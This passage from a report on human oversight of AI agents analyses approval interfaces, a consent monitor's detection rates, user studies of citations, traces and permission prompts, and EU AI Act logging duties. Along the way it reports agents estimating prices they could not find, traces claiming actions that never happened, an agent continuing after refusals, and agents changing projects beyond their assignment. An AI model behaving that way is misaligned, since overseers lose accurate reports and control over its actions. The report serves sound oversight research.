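The first interface was an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact arguments, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. CCL showed the same facts as the third interface, arranged by the four principles.

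| | Ordinary prompt | Exact arguments | Log in order of time | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Benign requests approved (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
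| Workload score (lower is easier) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The Brier score measures how well people's stated confidence matched their results.

The important comparison is between the last two columns, because the plain log and CCL contained identical facts. Most tests of a new screen compare it with whatever people used before, which usually shows less information. By that comparison, CCL cut unsafe approvals by 30.8 percentage points in Hossain and colleagues' study, but the plain log accounts for 22.5 of those points. Only the remaining 8.3 can be due to how CCL arranged the facts. CCL also withheld the monitor's verdict, since a verdict would have been an extra fact, so the study doesn't show whether people decide better or worse when the screen also displays "this breaks your rule".

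The 8.3-point difference is uncertain. After adjusting for the task, its length, the order of trials and differences between people, Hossain and colleagues estimate a difference of −7.9 points. Given their model and data, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −19.7 and +3.8 points (the 95% credible interval). CCL could plausibly prevent an unsafe approval in about one of every five requests, or slightly increase unsafe approvals.

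People also approved slightly fewer benign requests with CCL than with the log. The adjusted difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to +7.5, so a large drop remains possible. Comprehension was 5.1 points higher with CCL after adjustment, but that interval also includes zero. The clearest gain was in median decision time, which was 5.4 seconds shorter, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds that only just excludes zero. People using CCL still took about twice as long as people with the ordinary prompt.

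CCL did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. The numbers are small, but lineage tracking is supposed to help with this kind of case. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. For the payment, the derivation could be four short lines: the revised invoice named a new account, the agent copied it into the payment form, the form made it the supplier's default, and future payments will go there too.

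#### How many decisions such a study needs

A study can miss a real difference because it is too small. The usual formula for the number of decisions *n* per interface is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.325 for the log and p₂ = 0.242 for CCL:

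$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.219 + 0.183)}{0.083^2} \approx 460$$

The study had 120 unsafe requests per interface, about a quarter of that number. By the same formula, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size was only about 30%. A study this small would likely produce an interval that includes zero whether or not CCL works.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but each participant judged six unsafe requests, and someone who is careless with one tends to be careless with others. At six decisions per person, 460 decisions would require 77 people per interface, but the study had only 20. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, a figure assumed here for illustration, the requirement would rise to about 690 decisions, or 115 people per interface.

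### What the monitor misses

The volunteers always saw correct consequence statements. In real use, the monitor has to work them out, and a violation that it misses never reaches the screen. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the monitor separately on 120 scripted violations and 120 matching benign cases:

| | Alert | No alert | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 107 | 7 | 6 |
| Benign cases | 5 | 113 | 2 |

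It caught 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. When the researchers removed the lineage links, it caught 48 of the 80, compared with 16 without the accumulated state of files, recipients and permissions, and 30 without the user's policy. A general warning about sensitive actions is thus a poor substitute for the user's own restriction.

The monitor raised five false alerts in 120 benign cases, in a test where half of the cases were violations. If violations were rarer, a larger share of its alerts would be false. Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 payments break a rule. At the same rates, the monitor would raise about 89 correct alerts and 413 false ones, so fewer than one alert in five would be right. An officer could soon get used to dismissing them.

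The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In simulated runs with two small open models, blocking both violations and unknowns reduced the number of runs with an executed unsafe effect from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer benign tasks. The result depends heavily on complete records. When part of the event data was missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown reduced the share of benign tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing.

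### From 214 events to seven lines

Applied to the payment, the six steps of selection give seven lines:

| Line on the screen | Events | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 48,200.00 euros to supplier S-1093, account ending 771 | E214 | Pending action |
| Supplier's default account already changed from 204 to 771 | E214 | Side effect |
| Amount and account come from the revised invoice; the first invoice was for 42,000.00 euros | E140, E12 | Lineage |
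| Approved: 42,000.00 euros to the account ending 204 | E88 | Rule, differs from the payment |
| "Price increases above 5% require the buyer's prior written consent"; this increase is 14.8% | E31, clause 7.2 | Rule |
| No written consent found in the procurement mailbox or contract archive; department head's mailbox not searched | E197 | Missing evidence |
| 208 other events in 4 groups | Open list | Grouped |

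Software can use a template to write the combined statement above the buttons: "This payment is 6,200 euros more than the department head approved and goes to a different account."

The last line lets readers check what the screen left out. Suppose its four groups are 120 calls to the language model, 52 reads of other files, 24 searches that returned results and 12 system messages. The officer can open any group, and an auditor can review them later. Some events should never go into a group, whatever the lineage shows: failed calls, empty searches that concern this payment, requests for permission, and anything that changed data outside the agent's own workspace.

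Some payments will produce more lines than there is room for. A fixed limit would cut the last ones, so missing evidence and any differences from an approval should come directly after the pending action. If some lines have to be hidden until the officer clicks, they should be evidence that agrees with what the officer already sees.

### What happens if the display drops E197

Suppose the screen shows everything except the sixth line. The officer notices that E88 doesn't cover the payment and passes it to the finance director, who has a higher limit. The director phones the supplier, confirms the new account and approves 48,200 euros. Every field of the comparison now matches.

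Clause 7.2 is still on the screen, but the officer can't tell whether the supplier has written consent, whether the agent searched and found none, or whether nobody looked. The first seems most likely because a valid approval appears next to the clause. The officer releases the money, and the company pays 6,200 euros that the contract may have allowed it to refuse. A model-written summary could make this more likely by also leaving out the clause, since there is little to write about it when there is no consent to report.

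Omissions like this are hard to find afterwards because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information leaves no words in the summary to inspect. Their test changes one fact in the source and measures whether a language model then assigns the existing summary a lower probability. For E197, the test would replace "0 results" with something like "1 result: signed consent". The probability should fall clearly if the summary covers the search; if it hardly changes, the summary probably leaves the search out. Karkehabadi and colleagues call the approach promising, but not yet reliable when the wording changes and the meaning stays the same.

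*OmitEHR* (2026) looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records by checking whether each sentence in the source belongs in the summary and whether the summary contains it. A model learns which sentences belong from clinicians' past summaries, which is sensible where those summaries are good. In purchasing, if officers' old notes rarely mentioned searches that found nothing, a model trained on them would learn that E197 doesn't belong.

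A checking model may have instructions to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt of a model that checked AI-written clinical notes in a working product. The prompt stated that missing information was not an error and that the model must not flag it. A note that left out an allergy could have passed that check.

With selection, checking for omissions is much simpler because every line carries its event numbers. The company lists the kinds of events that a payment screen must show, including searches for required documents that found nothing. Software compares that list with the events behind the seven lines. If E197 is missing, the software keeps the "release" button inactive until its line is back on the screen.

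## How people use citations, traces and approval prompts

The seven-line payment screen helps only if the officer reads and acts on it. If the officer released the 48,200 euros with E88 and E197 in view, that would be overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output when the available evidence could have shown the error. Many studies measure something easier, such as how much people say they trust an answer or how long they take to review it, but both can change without people catching more errors.

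### Random citations and reported trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people through an online research panel. Each person asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some people received links from a web search for the answer, while others received random links belonging to earlier participants' questions.

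| Citations per answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

These are small differences, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and five citations did no better than one.

The result for random links is weaker than the abstract suggests. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimate that citations added 0.39 points and that random links reduced this gain by 0.27, leaving about 0.13 points over an answer with no citations. They state in the abstract that the increase held even for random citations, but they report no test of whether those 0.13 points differ from zero.

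The analysis also treats 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the standard errors would almost double. The overall effect of citations would still be distinguishable from zero, but the penalty for random links would not.

People rarely checked the links. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. This happened for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), although 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Seeing the address may have lowered their opinion of the answer, or they may have checked because they already had doubts; the study can't separate these explanations. People who checked a random link did not trust the next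 few answers less.

Ouyang and Narechania found similarly low use of references in their study of nine chat systems. They asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of the systems' answers, without mentioning references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The study reports no effect sizes, and mouse tracking doesn't record people who read a link's title without moving the cursor over it. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but the low use across all nine is consistent with Ding and colleagues' result.

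### PaperTrail's effect on trust and editing

People may ignore citations because a link leaves most of the checking to them. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested PaperTrail, an interface that does more of the checking. It splits an AI answer and its source papers into single claims and matches them, so the reader can see which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer omits. The comparison interface had ordinary source links, which opened the relevant passage.

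Twenty-six scientists and engineers from NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with each interface. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism.

| | Source links | PaperTrail | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.44 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | −0.23 |
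| Confidence in their edits and the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.14 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.52 |

Only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. The researchers trusted the model less but kept about as much of its text.

"Reliance" has a narrow meaning here. Martin-Boyle and colleagues compare the words of the original draft, *x*, with those of the edited version, *y*, after removing common words such as "the" but keeping negations such as "not":

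$$\text{Reliance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LD}(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

LD is the fewest words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and the vertical bars denote the number of words. In a draft with 150 counted words, correcting one false figure gives a reliance of 0.993, while deleting 15 accurate but clumsy words gives 0.9. The measure therefore can't show whether people corrected errors. Someone who checked every claim and rightly changed nothing would get the same score of 1 as someone who read nothing.

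The sample was also small. With 26 people, a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.55 standard deviations or larger, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of PaperTrail on editing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded twelve more participants, some because they had rushed through the tasks without using the interface and others because the system was too slow for them to engage with it. Excluding the first group matters for a payment screen, which has to work for people who rush.

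Time pressure probably explains some of the gap between trust and editing. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, the system responded slowly, and over half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". With source links, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a rank correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, that correlation was close to zero. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that PaperTrail made some people more trusting and others less, but 26 participants are too few to test that.

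### Three studies of agent traces

An agent's trace gives a reviewer more to look at than a list of citations does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace contains a plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

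#### Aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people do when they leave an agent to work in the background. One task was to find how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

The agent's most common mistake, made in six attempts, was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although Washington residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed that, one of whom happened to be watching at the right moment.

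The other tasks went better. One of nine results was wrong for adding a pizza to an online order, and five of ten were wrong for collecting tuna recipes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a trace that recorded three items added to the basket, although the browser showed two.

These figures measure how often the person and the agent together failed, so they could include people who noticed the estimated price but couldn't fix it. The question also had no single correct answer because daily prices varied, although Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had specified something else.

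#### Flowchart, citations and specification

The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants saw a finished task and its answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. Eight of the 12 people had taken part in the first study.

The flowchart showed the main actions in order. The citation display was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions behind the answer. The full trace was available in all three. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

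| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 525 s |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages. There were so few answers that the 95% interval for the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the specification runs from about −2 to +54 points, even if every judgement is treated as independent. Each display also had its own tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reasonably used the ranking to choose what to build next, but it doesn't establish that checklists are better than flowcharts.

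The specification was also slower, and some participants found it hard to follow without the order of events. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

#### The combined interface

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption led to the matching text and screenshot, and separate symbols showed whether a requirement was met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

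| | Original trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per judgement | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all judgements (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

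The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between means measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. People were faster on average, but the intervals for time include zero. People who missed an error felt more confident with the new interface. This was the clearest change, and it was for the worse, but it is based on 11 missed errors per interface and its interval only just excludes zero.

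The small gain in accuracy came from participants accepting more right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the original trace and the same number with the new interface. They rejected right answers twice with the original trace and never with the new interface, which accounts for the two extra correct judgements. For the payment screen, this would mean fewer good payments held but just as many bad ones released.

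The study could still have missed a real improvement. Detecting a rise from 54% to 74% in the share of errors caught, with 80% power, would take about 86 wrong answers per interface, and the study had 24. Participants could also use the browser freely, so many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

When people in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." People judged the agent's steps by how they would have done the task, which isn't careless in itself. In most cases the agent's plan was sensible, and the errors were in how it carried out the plan.

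Take the aquarium task. "Found the ticket prices and calculated the saving" is a sensible sequence, and a summary would contain it whether the agent read the youth price on the website or made it up. Bayes' rule shows why this step should change nobody's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{display})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{display})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{display} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{display} \mid \text{right})}$$

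Suppose one answer in four is wrong, so the odds of an error are 1 to 3. If the step appears equally often in right and wrong runs, seeing it leaves the odds at 1 to 3. If a line such as "Youth price: estimated, none found" were ten times as common in wrong runs, seeing it would raise the odds to 10 to 3, or a 77% chance of an error. The line is no longer than the step it replaces, but it is about something that differs between right and wrong runs.

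The presence of evidence can also persuade people that a wrong answer is right. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others looked at only one screenshot, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they hadn't. In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

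The green ticks in the new interface may have contributed to the false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made the annotations by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong, so the display showed a tick whenever the trace recorded a requirement as met. Such a tick presents the agent's own report in a more convincing form. A tick next to "Approved" on the payment screen would have the same problem if it came from the agent's summary.

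Martin-Boyle and colleagues explain this more generally as people falling back on fast, intuitive judgement even when they know a task needs careful thought. People need regular patterns and feedback to develop good intuition, and AI review often lacks both. A model's errors are hard to predict, and the reviewer seldom finds out which ones got through. An officer who releases a hundred payments without hearing of a problem may have made no mistakes, or may not have been told about them.

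### How developers read permission prompts

A trace usually arrives when the work is over, whereas an approval prompt interrupts someone who wants the work to continue. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. These are some of their answers:

| Statement | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
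| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I check write, delete and privileged actions more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Respondents could select more than one statement. In another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which seems inconsistent with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. All these answers are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that more than a third have become less careful. They recruited partly through online communities and professional contacts, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

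Developers in the interviews described two pressures, habit and fatigue. Habit sets in when the prompts look alike, and one developer "stopped caring" after a series of them. Fatigue comes from the number of prompts and the lack of time. Another developer complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent. A third said that with three hours to deliver, they would skip the review, test the result and ship it if it worked.

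Users also can't always tell whether an agent has respected a refusal. One developer turned down several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach. For the payment, the interface needs to offer "do not use this draft" and "do not pay the account ending 771 by any route" as separate choices.

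#### What a high approval rate means

*Let the Agent Do It?* cites a 93% user approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The rate comes from real use, but it doesn't measure how many bad requests people approve. If 93% of the requests were harmless, careful users would approve about that many.

When unsafe requests are rare, a company that tracks only the overall approval rate can hardly tell a reviewer who approves more than half of them from one who refuses them all. In the Cumulative Consent Ledger study, volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 92% of benign requests and 55% of unsafe ones. If 2% of requests were unsafe, reviewers who behaved the same way would approve 91% of all requests. If they refused every unsafe request instead, they would approve 90%.

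Approval times would give a company a little evidence of how carefully people review. An officer who approves a 48,200-euro payment in one second has not compared the accounts, but one who takes a minute may have spent it on something else. To learn how well people review, the company has to know which proposals were bad.

### Spot checks instead of full reviews

Developers who can't read everything look for something quicker to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Participants rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards, with four shortcuts:

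- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They accepted the code if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed method names, file lists or summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

These shortcuts differ a lot in quality. A plan is weak evidence of what an agent did, because the comparison of plans with logs showed that agents drop a good part of their planned steps. A test result is much better if software ran the test and the test covers what matters, since the result depends on the code itself. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. Relying on tests moves the work into writing and reviewing them, but they are shorter than the code and a team can reuse them.

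The riskiest shortcut is trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area, where the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents are unlikely to make the same mistake, and two agents that read the same forged invoice would both return the account ending 771.

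The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is hard to dispute given how much code agents produce. But the interviews didn't measure how many errors the developers missed, so they can't show which shortcuts are good enough.

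### When checking costs less than guessing

The results so far may look like a case against evidence displays, but people also skip checks that would take too long or reveal too little. A check pays for itself when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where *p* is the probability that the proposal is wrong, *d* the probability that the check reveals this, *L* the loss it would prevent, and *c* the cost of checking.

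Suppose 1% of payments contain an overcharge of 6,200 euros and a check would reveal 80% of these overcharges. The check is then worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 6,200, or about 50 euros per payment. If the officer's time costs 60 euros an hour, spending an hour on the whole contract costs more than the check is worth, so the officer would be right to skip it. Comparing two sums and two account numbers side by side takes perhaps 20 seconds and costs about 33 cents, so that check is worth doing.

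The time a check takes, how much it reveals and the consequences of an error explain several of the findings. Hovering over a citation in Ding and colleagues' experiment took about a second, but a web address reveals little, and participants faced no penalty for a wrong answer. PaperTrail's matched claims revealed more, but people didn't have time to check them. The flowchart was quick to read but didn't show errors in execution. Test results appeal to developers because they are quick to check and informative.

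Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which verifiable sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, and other work in which explanations did the same under certain conditions. The Cumulative Consent Ledger study also found a drop in unsafe approvals, but that result was uncertain.

A good display can still fail because the officer spends the time checking, while the company loses the 6,200 euros if a bad payment goes through. The officer also has to guess *p*, and lowers the guess with every payment that turns out fine. In the permissions survey, 31.8% of respondents pay less attention once an agent has proved reliable. This is sensible if the agent's mistakes have become rarer and no more expensive, but few reviewers can know whether they have.

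The participants in these studies were online volunteers, students, technology employees, NASA researchers and software developers. None of the studies observed a procurement officer or a clinician at work. Professionals who are personally accountable for a decision may check more, but they also handle long queues, as the developers do, so it isn't clear which way the results would change.

### Fewer prompts

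Removing prompts for harmless actions should leave users more attention for the rest. The permissions survey gives some idea of which prompts to remove. In it, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. But 61.7% would never let an agent access sensitive data, so allowing every read would go too far. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action can be undone and keeping the strongest warnings for those that can't. Under that rule, the agent could search for documents and prepare drafts without asking, but it would need permission to change a supplier's default account.

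Letting people write their own standing rules is a less promising way to reduce prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan, separate from the VibeTrace study, in which 113 people supervised an agent's actions over a simulated day. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back, and then explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

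An agent can also do too much within its permissions. One developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed others too. If a company removes prompts, somebody still needs to review the net effects at the end. But if that is the only review, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In another experiment cited in *Let the Agent Do It?*, by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps. For the payment, a sensible compromise would be one confirmation when the account changes and one before release.

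### Visible assumptions

Participants in the second trace study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. In the third study, three people disagreed with an assumption and would have changed it if the task had been their own. Showing assumptions is useful even when the answer is otherwise correct, because the agent can't determine which choice the person would have made.

In the third study, though, showing assumptions and requirements alongside the trace did not help people catch more errors. One participant accepted an answer partly because "the assumptions make sense to me as well". Two others worried that an overview with few assumptions had probably missed some. The list contains only what its author recognised as an assumption, so its length is a poor guide to how many the answer depends on.

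The officer can check an assumption more easily when the screen shows what to compare, for example the items on both invoices side by side. Otherwise the officer has to judge "Both invoices cover the same goods" by how plausible it sounds, as participants judged the agent's process.

### A required look at one item

An interface can require people to look at an item before they decide. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing such measures but did not include one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues say the extra step must be balanced, because people find ways around it if it is too demanding and go on as before if it is too slight. Martin-Boyle and colleagues place PaperTrail on the demanding side.

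For the payment, the interface could ask the officer to enter the last three digits of the account that the department head approved. The officer would have to find the answer, 204, in E88 and type it on a screen that proposes paying the account ending 771. This takes a few seconds, and it is hard to do without noticing that the accounts differ. Ticking a box labelled "I have reviewed the approval" also takes a few seconds, but the officer can do it without reading the approval.

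The question should appear only when software has found a difference or an unknown. If it appeared for every payment, the officer would soon type the digits without thinking, just as developers click through familiar prompts. The question also directs attention to one item, so the officer might correctly enter 204, phone the supplier about the account and forget the missing consent at E197. Only a trial that counts both kinds of error can show whether a required look catches more errors than it causes officers to miss.

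### Planted test cases

A company can also place payments with known errors in the queue and count how many its officers catch. This would directly measure how well they review payments, which approval rates and trust scores can't do, and give them feedback they otherwise lack. An officer who released a planted payment would see at once which line should have led them to stop it.

Estimating an officer's miss rate takes many test cases. If an officer catches all of *n* planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with missing 15% of such errors. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes about 60 cases with no misses, or more than a year at one case a week. Pooling the results of several officers is faster but hides differences between them.

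The result also applies only to the kinds of error that the company planted. Changed account numbers are easy to plant and fairly easy to spot, so a company that plants nothing else will overestimate how well its officers catch errors. Harder cases could include an approval for an earlier version of an invoice, or a payment for which nobody searched for the required consent. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, officers may also become more alert than usual.

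Officers should know that the queue contains test payments, but not which ones they are. Otherwise the first one they discover will look like a trap. Software must also stop every test payment after the officer presses "release", so that a missed one doesn't send real money to an invented account.

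## What law and professional guidance require a reviewer to be able to see

Probably no law requires the seven-line payment screen. The EU's AI Act does not treat paying a supplier as high-risk, and US rules for clinical software do not cover purchasing. But the AI Act would matter if the company used a similar agent to screen job applicants.

Suppose an AI agent proposes rejecting an applicant for a driving job, with the summary "No proof of a licence". Its log has 214 events. The 90th records that the agent tried to open the applicant's scanned licence but the file failed to load. A hiring manager has to accept or reject the proposal.

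Some laws require the company only to store such a log, while others require it to make the content usable by a person, which is harder. A rule is of the first kind if a bare link to all 214 events would satisfy it. The legal texts are rarely explicit about this, so most of the answers below are interpretation.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, including employment, education and credit assessment. Annex I covers AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, here the employer, the "deployer".

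In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. The amendment moved the compliance deadline for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For Annex I systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028. The hiring system falls under Annex III, so its provider has until December 2027 to meet Articles 12, 13 and 14, and the employer has the same deadline for Article 26.

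#### Article 12: logging

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and letting the deployer monitor how it runs. These purposes do not include helping a manager decide about one applicant.

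The article lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and so lists none for hiring. Biometric identification logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

The 214-event log would probably satisfy Article 12 even if the hiring manager had no link to it. A less complete log might also satisfy it, because Article 12 does not specify which fields a hiring system must record. *Auditable Agents* showed that a missing field can make a rule impossible to check.

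*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading of Article 12, under which logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This fits Article 12's purposes, since an employer can hardly monitor a system without knowing whether managers review its proposals. But Article 12 doesn't mention records of roles, delegation or oversight outside its list for biometric systems, and a more detailed log would still be a record for later use rather than information shown to a reviewer during the decision.

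#### Articles 13 and 14: information and oversight

Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use, including, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Much of this can go in a manual, but a manager who has read there what a file error means still won't know that a particular applicant's licence failed to load.

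Article 14 has the most direct bearing on the screen. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the text mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools" as part of the design. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
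- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it.

A manager who sees only "No proof of a licence" can't interpret that output correctly, because the applicant did supply a file. With a link to the log, the manager could find the error. But if 200 people apply and each log has 214 entries, reading them at two seconds an entry would take almost 24 hours. A link alone therefore probably doesn't satisfy Article 14 in a busy hiring office. It might for a single senior appointment, if the reviewer is trained and has a good search tool and enough time.

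Article 14 doesn't prescribe a format, so the provider could meet it with a screen quite different from the seven lines. Unlike the US intelligence agencies' sourcing standards, it has no rules on citations, and it doesn't mention verbatim quotations or failed searches.

#### Article 26: the employer's duties

Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could breach these duties even with a perfect interface, for instance by giving the manager no power to overrule the agent.

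Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The six-month minimum comes from Article 19 for providers and Article 26 for deployers, although Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* lists it under Article 12. Because the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, an employer may have none to keep if the vendor holds the only copy, so its contract needs to secure access.

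#### Article 86: the rejected applicant

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. It covers most Annex III uses and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In hiring, the applicant can then ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

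Sending the applicant the log would almost certainly not be enough. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a concise and intelligible explanation. The case interpreted a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but a 214-event log is very close to a detailed description of every step.

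Article 86 also gives the employer a reason to store the decision trail, because someone reading only the log could wrongly conclude that the manager had considered the file error.

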